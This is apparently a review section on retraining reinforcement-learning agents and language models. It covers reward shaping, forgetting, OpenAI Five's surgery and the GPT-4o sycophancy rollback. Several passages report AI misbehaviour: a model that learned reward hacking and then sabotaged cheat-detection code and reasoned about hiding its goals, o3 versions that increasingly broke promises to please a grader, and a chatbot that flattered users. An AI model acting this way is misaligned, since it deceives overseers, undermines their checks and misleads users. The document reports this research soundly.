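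The researchers tested this on balancing a pole for up to 200 steps. The task reward was −1 for letting the pole fall, and a deliberately harmful shaping reward subtracted 0.1 whenever the agent reduced the pole's tilt. In the version with continuous actions, agents that simply added the harmful reward did poorly throughout. The two methods based on following updates reached about 180 steps, close to an agent with no shaping, and a third method reached about 130. All three methods learned negative weights for the harmful reward. New agents trained with those weights did better than agents with no shaping.

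A single learned weight worked better and faster than separate weights when the shaping was all good or all bad, but separate weights did best when it was half good and half bad. Adjusting the reward during training has its own risks, and Bahrpeyma lists the relationship between speed of adaptation and stability of learning as unresolved.

This kind of automation can save a designer from tuning a hint meant to speed up learning. It is much less suited to changing behaviour, because the upper level measures success by the original task reward. Avoiding the flower bed lowers that reward, so the program would tend to push the weight of the flower-bed penalty towards zero or below.

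Something similar happened when Hu and colleagues gave simulated robots a shaping reward for using little force in their joints, which earlier work had used as a safety constraint. On two of the five robots, their methods increased the force because this earned more task reward. That was a success by their measure, but would be a failure for a designer who wanted gentle movement. To protect the flowers with these methods, the designer would have to include them in the task reward and decide what they are worth, which is the same problem as before.

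### Rewards written by language models

A language model can write the reward function. Eureka, a 2024 system, uses a language model to write hundreds of candidate rewards and keeps improving the best ones in fast simulations. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked why such rewards go wrong. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward functions as short Python programs and trained PPO agents on them, mainly in small grid worlds.

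One recurring fault was "reward flooding", in which small rewards for routine actions outweigh the reward for finishing. One program gave 0.02 for every step forward, so 50 steps earned 1 point, and the agent walked in circles and completed the task only about 5% of the time. The other recurring fault was that the model made errors about how the software worked, such as confusing the numbers that stand for actions. Occasionally the added rewards were too small to have much effect.

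To repair these faults, the researchers trained an agent for 500 episodes and checked the result automatically. An average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% triggered a warning about possible flooding. If both figures were below 0.1, the check warned that the shaping might be too weak. The language model then received its old program, the results and the warnings, and wrote a new version, up to three times. The table shows average success rates over ten runs.

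| Task | No shaping | First draft | After diagnosis | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key, open a door, reach a goal (DoorKey-8×8) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Find a key along a corridor (KeyCorridor) | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Unlock a door and pick up a box | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| Get past lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Reach a goal across four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

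On the first task, agents trained separately on the same program did almost equally well, so most of the variation came from which program the model wrote. Rewriting the program should help most in this situation. On the last two tasks, agents did best without shaping.

The diagnosis accounts for only part of the gains. When the language model received just the success rate and average reward, with a request to do better, the results on the first two tasks were 68.6% and 11.5%. Adding a fixed list of common faults, with no diagnosis of the particular program, raised them to 87.6% and 70.7%. The remaining differences from full diagnosis were too small to distinguish from chance. The warnings could also mislead the model. In a test with three runs per version, removing the flooding warning raised success in the corridor from 71% to 100%.

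Wang and colleagues then made a fairer comparison, in which the language model had the same list of faults and a complete description of the software when it wrote the first draft. Across three language models and two tasks, none of the six differences between first drafts and diagnosed versions was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing four candidates and choosing among them, with the same total amount of training, was also competitive. A good description and a list of known mistakes may therefore provide much of the benefit that appeared to come from repeated diagnosis.

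With these systems, people don't have to write or adjust the reward formula, but someone still has to describe the task, choose what information the reward can use, define success and set the thresholds for the warnings. Those thresholds also need tuning, and the best values differed between tasks. If the description of the delivery robot's job mentioned only parcels, a language model could write a reward that got every parcel to the door, and the automatic checks would not flag a robot that crossed the flower bed each time.

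## Experiments on what agents lose when they are retrained

Training a delivery robot on a new reward can damage what it already does well. In some games and robot tasks, agents that started from a good policy lost so much of it that they ended up no better than agents trained from random weights.

### Skills that vanish before the agent needs them

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, studied agents that could already do the later part of a task but handled the early part badly. Until such an agent learns to get past the early part, all its training comes from there. Because the agent uses the same weights throughout the task, this training also changes what it does in the later part, and it gets no experience there that would correct the damage.

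In one task, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object to a target, pull a peg out of a wall and push an object around a wall, all in one episode. The arm had already trained on the last two stages until it always succeeded. When it then trained on the whole sequence, its success at the final stage fell to zero within 100,000 steps, while it was still learning the early stages. It relearned the final stage slowly and ended up doing it differently. Overall, its results were almost the same as those of an arm trained from scratch. Adding even one unfamiliar stage before the familiar ones removed most of the benefit of the old skills, and each further stage reduced it more.

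The same thing happened, less severely, in Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had learned to play from the seventh room onwards and then had to play the whole game from the first room. Its success rate in the seventh room dropped considerably. The rate began to recover only after about 20 million steps, when the agent started reaching that room again, and never returned to its original level.

Wołczyk and colleagues built a toy task that shows how this works. An agent walks right to fetch an apple and then left to bring it home. It observes −c on the way out and c on the way back, and it steps right with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·o + b))), where o is the observation and w and b are its two weights. It has already learned the way back. The gradient of w·o + b is (−c, 1) on the way out and (c, 1) on the way back, so the inner product that measures interference is 1 − c². If c is below 1, learning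 to go right on the way out also makes the agent go right on the way back, where it should go left. In the experiments, forgetting was worse with smaller values of c. It was also worse when the apple was farther away, because the agent then took longer to reach the part of the task it knew.

The largest loss was in NetHack, a dungeon game that generates new levels for each playthrough. The starting policy had learned by imitating a rule-based program over 115 billion steps of play. It had seen examples from every part of the game, but it imitated them imperfectly and rarely left the first level. The table shows average scores after different kinds of further training.

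| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5,218 |
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | 776 |
| Continued training, no protection | 647 |
| Continued training, elastic weight consolidation | 3,976 |
| Continued training, replay of the program's games | 7,610 |
| Continued training, KL penalty on the agent's own games | 10,588 |

Without protection, the agent lost almost nine-tenths of its score during continued training and finished below an agent that had never seen the game. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers switched off the usual bonus for varied actions only when they used a protection. Some of the loss was due to the reward rather than to interference. One level contains a box-pushing puzzle that brings no reward at first but unlocks useful equipment later, and the unprotected agent gave it up for strategies that brought rewards sooner.

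The best way to protect old skills during retraining depended on where the old policy was good. In NetHack it was decent everywhere, so the best method was kickstarting, which applies a KL penalty in the situations the agent is currently visiting. The same penalty failed completely on the robot arm and in Montezuma's Revenge, because the old policy had never trained on the early stages and the penalty kept the agent close to that policy's bad behaviour there. With replay, which applied the penalty only in situations from the earlier training, the arm completed all four stages in 80% of episodes.

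Wołczyk and colleagues warn that protecting a policy's old behaviour can stop the policy from improving where it was poor, as the delivery robot's policy is at the flower bed. They also warn that it may be hard to tell when the old behaviour is worth keeping.

### Networks that stop learning

Keeping the old weights can cause trouble even if the agent forgets nothing, because a network that has trained for a long time may learn new things poorly. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) describes one form of this problem. An agent that trains heavily on its first experiences can fit them so closely that it learns little from later ones. In an extreme test, the researchers collected 100 steps of experience from a simulated four-legged robot and updated the agent's networks on them 100,000 times. The agent never recovered during the normal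 training that followed.

"The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning" periodically reset the last layers of an agent's network to random weights, or the whole network if it was small, while keeping the stored experience. Performance collapsed after each reset but usually recovered quickly, often to a higher level than before, because the fresh layers could learn from everything the agent had stored. Resetting suits algorithms that keep a large store of past steps. An algorithm such as PPO, which discards its experience after a few updates, would have to collect it again.

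Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) studied the problem over much longer periods in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They trained an image network to tell two kinds of object apart, then another two, and so on. Its accuracy on new pairs fell from 89% early in the sequence to 77% by the 2,000th pair, about the same as a linear model. They saw a similar decline in reinforcement learning when they trained a simulated four-legged robot with PPO and changed the floor's friction every few million steps.

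One proposed repair, continual backpropagation, regularly resets a very small number of the network's least-used units, which avoids the collapse that follows a larger reset. But a unit that seems unused may matter in rare situations. If a delivery robot met a child only once a month, the units involved in stopping for children might look idle for most of its training.

Loss of plasticity is probably a minor concern for a designer who corrects a robot once. It is a bigger concern for a team that has been training the same network for years. Resetting layers is the remedy, but the agent then loses whatever those layers had stored until it learns it again, which conflicts with the team's reason for keeping the old weights.

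### Ten runs of the same training

Training from scratch avoids weights that earlier training has made less able to learn, but the result depends partly on chance. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings. They changed only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the other chance events in a run. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the two learning curves were so far apart that they could have come from different algorithms.

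The same problem appeared in 2026 in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's wall task, where three of ten identically trained agents never learned. If a designer trains one robot with the flower-bed penalty and one without it, and the first performs worse, the penalty may not be the cause. The designer would need several training runs of each kind to find out.

Running several seeds and keeping the best agent helps with whatever the designer measures, but it does little for habits that nobody tests.

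### Language models and the cost of new skills

Early language models trained on human preferences lost some of their other abilities. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to make GPT-3 more helpful. People preferred the new model's answers, but it did worse at answering questions about a passage and at translating French into English. The researchers reduced these losses by mixing updates on GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning, a form of replay. This worked better than a stronger KL penalty, which lowered the reward and still did not restore all the scores.

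More recent work suggests that the kind of training greatly affects how much further training damages a language model, although those earlier results were often taken to mean that it generally does damage. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task.

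Scores on unrelated tests hardly changed as the model improved at the new task through reinforcement learning, but they fell substantially when it improved through supervised fine-tuning. In mathematics, even a small gain from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in those scores.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves the policy. Suppose a model is trained to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, and any even digit counts as a correct answer for an even input. Shown a 4, it outputs "4" with probability 0.5, "8" with probability 0.1 and some odd digit otherwise. Reinforcement learning samples from these answers and makes the rewarded ones more likely. If it removed the odd answers and rescaled the rest, the model would output "4" 83% of the time and "8" 17% of the time. The KL divergence of this policy from the old one is log(1/0.6) =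 0.51, the smallest possible for a policy that is always right. But if every even digit in the supervised fine-tuning data happens to be labelled "8", the model is trained to output "8" every time, which is also always right but has a divergence of log(1/0.1) = 2.30.

For rewards that are either 0 or 1, they proved that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training ends at the successful policy with the smallest divergence from the old one. They then trained a small network on the digit task and measured how much it forgot about recognising clothes. The KL divergence on the digit task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), whichever training method they used. For the language models, it accounted for 71%. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58%.

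Two further experiments support this explanation. When the researchers chose labels for the digits that kept the divergence as small as possible, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They also tested whether reinforcement learning's advantage came from discouraging wrong answers, which ordinary supervised fine-tuning doesn't do. A version of reinforcement learning that used only correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as the full method, while a supervised method with added wrong answers did not, so the advantage came from training the model on its own outputs.

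*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives a related explanation for why training on correct examples can still do damage. In a simple linear model, example answers have a style as well as a meaning, and fitting the style can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on older tasks. A reward for correctness does not favour one style over another.

### Challenges from 2026

The law that Shenfeld and colleagues propose is surprising because it predicts the loss of old abilities from behaviour on the new task alone. It can't hold for every policy. The two-weight robot described earlier could behave the same way at the flower bed with either of two settings, so the divergence measured there would be the same, but only one setting spoiled its behaviour on the clear path.

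Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, with experiments on models that take in images and text. They suspected that earlier studies had found little forgetting partly because those studies used a narrow range of tasks or old datasets that might have been in the models' original training data. They therefore trained a 4-billion-parameter model on five recent, varied datasets one after another, covering medical images, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. The table compares average accuracy on the tasks just after the model learned each one with average accuracy at the end of the sequence. GRPO and GSPO are two common reinforcement learning algorithms for language models.

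| Training | Just after learning | At the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 points |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 points |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 points |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 points |

Reinforcement learning clearly caused forgetting here, though only about half as much as supervised fine-tuning. The model also lost some of its original abilities, with its average on 11 other tests falling from 59.5% before any of this training to 53.1% with GRPO, 50.9% with GSPO and 44.9% with supervised fine-tuning. These results agree with *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but the forgetting was too large to call "minimal".

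The KL penalty helped in this table, but across three sizes of model it did not reliably improve final accuracy, and it consistently reduced how much the models learned. Luo and colleagues point out that such a penalty applies only to the new task's questions, whereas forgetting happens on the old ones. They proved that the loss of return on an old task is at most

B √(H·D / 2)

where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens (pieces of words) and D is the average KL divergence per token, measured on the old task. With a reward between 0 and 1, answers of up to 500 tokens and D = 0.0001, the loss can't exceed about 0.16. At D = 0.001 the limit is already 0.5, so for long answers the guarantee is useful only if the policy barely moves. It also requires data from the old task, which a designer may no longer have.

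Some smaller studies suggest that distance is only part of the explanation. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), a supervised model and one that learned from a teacher while training on its own outputs drifted almost equally far by another measure, yet kept 83% and 95% of their earlier abilities, respectively. A third model, trained with reinforcement learning, drifted about as far and forgot even less, but gained only 2.4 points on the mathematics it was practising. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared the internal circuits of a small language model before and after training on science questions. Reinforcement learning preserved more of these circuits than supervised fine-tuning, but the model learned the new task more slowly. A model that has learned little has also had less opportunity to forget, which is a reason to compare methods at equal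 performance, as Shenfeld and colleagues did.

Losses can also be close to zero. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that further reinforcement learning had a negligible effect on how well several models derived from DeepSeek-R1 followed instructions, although this result comes from a single test of one ability.

### Bad habits that spread, and good ones

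Training can worsen a model's behaviour without reducing its abilities. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a language model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending a test program early so that it reported success. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that allowed such cheating.

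At about the point when the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave on tests unrelated to the training tasks. When asked to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. It also cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about hiding its goals, although nobody had trained it to do any of these things. Because the researchers supplied the documents and chose tasks that could be exploited, the experiment shows that learning to cheat can lead to other misbehaviour, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

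Standard safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but the model still misbehaved in tasks where it acted more independently. Preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, or telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting all worked better. The last method, called inoculation prompting, cut misbehaviour on other tests by 75% to 90% even though the model still cheated. Presumably a model that cheats with permission doesn't learn to break rules in general. However, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites newer work in which inoculation prompting still led to undesirable behaviour elsewhere.

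Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for a change that ordinary tests would miss. A model may do what its developers want because they want it, or because it expects a reward from the grader, the program that scores its answers. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right things. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards honesty, while OpenAI's leadership prefers finishing the task by any means. The other set reverses these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a task that the models could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

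They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during its reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 24% of the time if they said it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more often with the grader on programming style, while their behaviour changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. This makes it less likely that later versions were simply more responsive to whatever the documents said.

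The trend varied between tests, and the finished o3 had further training that these versions had not. Still, Højmark and colleagues describe a change that comparing scores before and after retraining would not reveal. A delivery robot's network is much too simple to have beliefs about its designer, but a language model can learn to track whoever is scoring it without visibly changing its behaviour during training.

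Good behaviour may also spread beyond the tasks used to train it. OpenAI researchers supplemented a model's ordinary reinforcement learning with a small share of conversations designed to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the model improved on 44 of 53 tests of behaviour such as deception, reward hacking and flattery. Training on health conversations alone improved results outside health, and training without any health or science data still improved results on health.

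The traits were also harder to remove. Hostile prompts had much less effect on this model than on an ordinary one, and further training on harmful examples weakened the traits less. The Decoder reports that the model remained equally responsive to helpful instructions. A count of improved tests does not show how large the improvements were, and the evidence comes from the company that built the model. Still, the results suggest that retraining can have beneficial side effects when the added data rewards behaviour that developers want everywhere. Developers would want to be sure of the traits first, because a mistaken one might be equally hard to remove.

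### What separates small losses from large ones

Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, tried to find out which factors limit how much a model loses when it is retrained. They used large robot models that turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. The models learned one task after another by reinforcement learning, with no special protection against forgetting, and lost less than 2 percentage points on earlier tasks.

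The researchers did not train all the weights, however. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + BA

For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, B might have 32 columns and A 32 rows. Training then adjusts 256,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Hu and colleagues removed one component at a time to see which ones mattered. The last column of the table shows the average drop in the model's success on tasks it had already learned during the sequence.

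| Version | Success before | Success after | Success on other tasks after | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, reinforcement learning, LoRA | 56.9% | 81.2% | 57.1% | 0.3 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead | 56.9% | 29.9% | 1.1% | 78.7 points |
| All weights trained | 56.9% | 7.3% | 0% | 40.9 points |
| Small network instead | 66.8% | 13.1% | 0% | 11.4 points |

(The small network forgot less than the other two altered versions mainly because it had learned little that it could lose.)

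Training all the weights left the model with almost no success at anything, which is a serious warning about full retraining, but the cause is uncertain. LoRA's low-rank restriction does not seem to explain why it forgot less, because LoRA with 512 columns instead of 32 changed the weights in about as many independent directions as full training did and still forgot only 0.6 points. Full training moved the weights about ten times as far, and it changed some layers much more than others. Such a broad failure may also be a breakdown in training rather than ordinary forgetting, and smaller updates to all the weights might have prevented it. Shenfeld and colleagues saw little forgetting in language models whose weight changes were not low-rank, so training without that restriction is not always destructive.

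Larger networks probably keep more of their old skills because two random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular. With 100 weights, the inner product of two random gradients of length 1 is typically around 0.1, and with a million weights it is around 0.001. Real gradients are not random, but Hu and colleagues measured how strongly new updates affected weights that mattered for the old skills, and on a scale from 0 to 1 they found 0.16 for the small network and 0.02 for the large one. Wołczyk and colleagues tested much smaller networks, and the larger ones among them did not clearly do better.

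Protections against forgetting mostly hindered retraining when little would have been lost without them. With elastic weight consolidation, the large robot model reached 66.1% on the tasks in the table, compared with 81.2% without protection. With replay of expert demonstrations it reached 80.2%, so replay did almost no harm but didn't help either. In NetHack, the same two kinds of protection had multiplied the score by six and almost twelve. A designer therefore needs to measure how much an agent loses without protection before deciding how much to use.

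Luo and colleagues tested a less resource-intensive protection on their sequence of five tasks. After each task, their method marks the weights that changed most and penalizes later changes to them. This reduced the loss to 2.4 points, with final accuracy of 67.3%. When the method marked random weights instead, final accuracy was 56.2%, about the same as with no protection. The penalty is proportional to the size of the change, which keeps most marked weights fixed. With a penalty proportional to the square of the change, which allows many small changes, final accuracy was only 57.4%.

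The protected model's average score on the 11 outside tests rose from 59.5% to 64.3%, but its score on one test of understanding everyday scenes fell from 68% to 49%. The method protects nothing in the first round of training, because there is no record yet of which weights have moved. To use it on a robot already in service, the designer would need the robot's weights from before and after its original training.

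The delivery robot has few of the advantages that limited what agents lost in these experiments. Its network is small, retraining might change all its weights, and the behaviour that needs correcting comes early in each trip. If the robot stays at the gate while it learns to avoid the flower bed, it gets no practice at the rest of the route. Starting some training trips beyond the flower bed would provide that practice.

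## Reports from large training projects and deployed systems

Most of the experiments described so far used agents that researchers could train many times and compare. Teams that build the largest systems usually train one agent for weeks or months and change it as they go, so it is hard to infer causes from their reports. But the reports are a good guide to what retraining costs, and describe what happened when flawed rewards affected products in public use.

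### Ten months without starting again

On June 30, 2018, OpenAI started training OpenAI Five, an agent that plays Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or about 20,000 steps for the agent. OpenAI Five beat the world champions after ten months. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that during those months the game's publisher released new versions, and the team added characters, items and inputs, enlarged the network and adjusted parts of the reward.

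Training to a high level took months, and a major change came about every two weeks, so restarting after each change was impractical. Restarting would have been safer, because it is hard to tell which of the old weights will still be useful. The team moved to a new version of the game eight days before the championship match, when it was far too late to restart.

Instead, the team used what it called surgery. It edited the old network to fit the changed task, made sure that the edited network behaved as before, and then resumed training. In the simplest case, the requirement is

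π_new(o) = π_old(o) for every observation o

where an observation is the set of numbers the agent receives about the game.

With w = (−4, 2), the two-weight robot drives on with probability 0.88 when the path is clear. Suppose the designer adds a sensor that reports 1 when a child is ahead, so the network needs a third weight. If that weight starts at a random value such as 3, the robot drives on with probability 0.99 when a child is ahead on an otherwise clear path. If it starts at 0, the robot behaves exactly as it did without the sensor until training changes the weight. OpenAI also started the new weights at 0 when it gave its agent new inputs, such as timers showing when certain objects would appear.

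Adding units to a layer takes more care, because new units whose weights were all zero would behave identically and training could never make them differ. The team therefore used random weights for the connections into the new units and zero for the connections out of them. The new units then differ from one another but don't affect the rest of the network until training changes their outgoing weights. This did not work for the network's memory, a layer whose outputs feed back into itself, so the team doubled that layer from 2,048 to 4,096 units using random weights small enough not to reduce the agent's skill noticeably.

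The agent could still lose skill once training resumed. A hand-written rule originally decided when to use buyback, which brings a dead character back into the game for a price. When the team handed this choice to the network all at once, the network initially made worse decisions than the rule. The agent then began adapting its whole strategy to games in which both sides misused buyback, and its overall skill dropped. The team learned to introduce such changes gradually, increasing the share of training games that included them from none to all, and to go back and try a slower increase if the agent got worse.

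A fifth of the training games were against older versions of the agent, partly to keep it from forgetting how to beat a variety of opponents, which is much the same purpose as replay. The team completed over twenty surgeries, but many other attempts failed. Removing parts of the network was mostly impossible, so the agent kept receiving obsolete inputs, which the team fixed at constant values.

### What a fresh start cost

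After the championship match, the team trained a second agent, Rerun, from random weights. Rerun used the final versions of the game, network and training code from the beginning. The table compares the two agents, with compute measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
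| Compute for updating the weights | 770 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |
| Time | 10 months | 2 months |
| Surgeries | over 20 | none |
| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

About 30% of the spending went on updating the weights, about 60% on running the training games and choosing the agent's moves, and the rest on overheads. Rerun used 1,024 graphics processors (GPUs) and 51,200 ordinary processors, so even the cheaper run cost far more than most research groups could afford.

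If the team had restarted after each of twenty major changes and trained for two months each time, the project would have taken 40 months and 3,000 petaflop/s-days of compute. Berner and colleagues call their version of this comparison naive, because a team that had to restart would have made fewer changes. Still, it shows why teams don't want to train from scratch during development, when the next change is often only a week or two away.

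Full retraining compares better when a project needs only a single correction at the end. Rerun, which started from scratch, used about a fifth as much compute as the original training and produced a much stronger agent. The team stopped Rerun while it was still improving, whereas the agent with the surgeries had levelled off at a lower level of skill. Continuing from the old weights reduced the compute needed for each change but seems to have limited the skill the agent could eventually reach.

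It isn't clear why Rerun won 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. OpenAI Five may have lost plasticity, since its weights had been through far more training. But Rerun also avoided months of experimental settings, some of which the team later reversed. The team didn't train a third agent that might have separated these explanations. They also trained only one agent of each kind, though a 98% win rate is hard to attribute to luck in the starting weights.

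Rerun also needed fewer resources because it trained new weights with a reward, inputs and settings that the team had already worked out over ten months of trial and error. A designer who retrains a delivery robot from scratch gets the same benefit only if the task and the reward are already right.

The fresh start also caused a problem that the original training had avoided. The Divine Rapier, an item in the game, drops when its owner dies, and an opponent can pick it up. Agents that trained with all the final items from the beginning started using the Rapier and got worse. When the team repeated the training without it, the agents kept improving. OpenAI Five had encountered the Rapier only late in training, after changes to its reward that may have made the item easier to handle. The order in which an agent learns things can therefore matter, and retraining from scratch changes that order.

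### A shaped reward in a large project

OpenAI Five also relied heavily on reward shaping. The team wanted it to win, but also rewarded or penalised it for events such as collecting resources and characters dying. Team members chose these extra signals once, at the start, from their knowledge of the game, and made only minor adjustments when the game changed. Berner and colleagues report that their first choice worked fairly well and that the extra signals were important for successful training. The driving researchers, by contrast, revised their rewards after watching each agent, although the Dota team had the advantage of knowing the game well and having a clear measure of success.

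The team found by accident that the shaped reward did not measure winning exactly. While investigating a failed surgery, a team member set 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero. The altered agent won about 55% of its games against the unaltered one, yet both earned about the same shaped reward. The team thinks training had missed this improvement because it did not noticeably increase the shaped reward.

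The team also used a penalty to discourage the agents' tendency to move as a group of five along one of the three paths between the bases. Grouping won fights early but gave up the resources on the other paths. The team randomly assigned each character to certain paths and penalized characters for leaving their assigned paths. A later comparison of early training with and without these assignments found little benefit, so the penalty may not have been necessary. Without that comparison, the team would probably have credited the penalty when the agents spread out.

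The developers deliberately changed another part of the reward during training. A setting called team spirit determined how far each character learned from its own rewards (0) or from those of the whole team (1). In short tests, agents with a setting of 0 learned fastest at the start, but agents with 0.5 soon did better. The developers started with a low setting and raised it over time, similar to the suggestion to start with a small crash penalty and raise it as a driving agent improves.

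### Arguments for reusing old training

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, argue that reusing earlier computation should be normal practice in research as well as in large projects. They estimate that repeating the training of AlphaStar, an agent that reached grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft, would cost several million dollars. Even the standard test of training an agent on more than 50 Atari games, with five runs of each, takes over 1,000 days of GPU time, which few groups can afford for every new idea.

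Experiments on Atari games suggest that starting from an old agent can save most of the new training. Researchers continued training agents that had nearly stopped improving after 200 million frames of play, using a lower learning rate. After 1 million more frames, the average score across ten games was 50% higher. With a newer optimiser, the program that turns gradients into weight changes, 20 million more frames brought the agents level with agents trained from scratch with that optimiser for 400 million frames. Including the original 200 million frames, the total was 220 million.

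Ordinary continued training needs a network of the same design. To transfer skill to a different kind of agent, Agarwal and colleagues trained a new agent on an old one's recorded games and choices of action, then gradually ended its reliance on the old one. With this method, QDagger, the new agent overtook the old one within 10 million frames, a fortieth of the number the old agent had needed. A similar agent without this help reached about 39% of the old agent's score. With other methods, the new agent got worse when the old agent's influence ended, and methods that kept the new agent close to the old one limited how far it could improve, as a KL penalty can.

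These experiments kept the objective the same, however. The old and new agents both tried to score points, so almost everything the old one had learned remained useful. To change an agent's behaviour, training has to keep some of that knowledge and undo the rest. The Atari results show that continued training can take little computation when the old policy only needs to improve, but the savings may not carry over to a robot that has to unlearn its best-learned route because it crosses a flower bed.

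In one experiment, the Dota team slightly changed the objective of a trained agent by continuing its training with different discount factors. The original discount factor, about 0.9993 per step, gave the agent a planning horizon of 180 seconds. Longer horizons, up to between 6 and 12 minutes, increased its win rate. The team also continued training one copy with the original horizon, so the gain cannot be due to extra training alone. This suggests that an established policy can adapt to a modest change in the weight given to future rewards.

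For language models, the available figures indicate the scale of training but not how much compute reinforcement learning takes. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. That is nearly a hundred times as many processors as Rerun used, and each is much more powerful. But the figure covers all of the model's training. Estimating the compute used to change the model's behaviour would require knowing how long the processors ran and what share of that time went to reinforcement learning.

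### A reward from users' thumbs

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

The company produces such updates by training an existing model on example answers and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update, the developers added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after an answer. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the signal could also reward flattery.

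The update also included more recent training data and changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

It is easy to see how separate tests could miss this. Suppose that a candid answer beats a flattering one by 0.20 on the main signal, and that each of three changes moves the comparison 0.08 towards flattery. With any one change, the candid answer still wins by 0.12. With all three, the flattering answer wins by 0.04, and training starts to favour it. (The numbers are invented, but any sum of rewards can tip over in this way.)

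Before releasing the combined model, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The company also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by measures such as their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and their choices between pairs of answers. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, so this check had much the same weakness as the new reward.

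The remaining check was the judgement of experienced testers. Some felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they were not checking for sycophancy and some were more concerned about its tone. OpenAI released the update anyway because the numbers were positive, and later called that decision wrong.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday the problem was obvious. That night, the company reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

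A rollback suited the situation because it did not require knowing the cause. Removing the thumbs signal from the reward would not have changed a model that was already trained. Retraining without the signal would have taken longer, and it might have failed if the other changes were responsible. Restoring the old weights undid the whole update, including any improvements. A rollback requires a saved earlier version that behaves acceptably, so it would not help the designer of a robot that has always crossed the flower bed.

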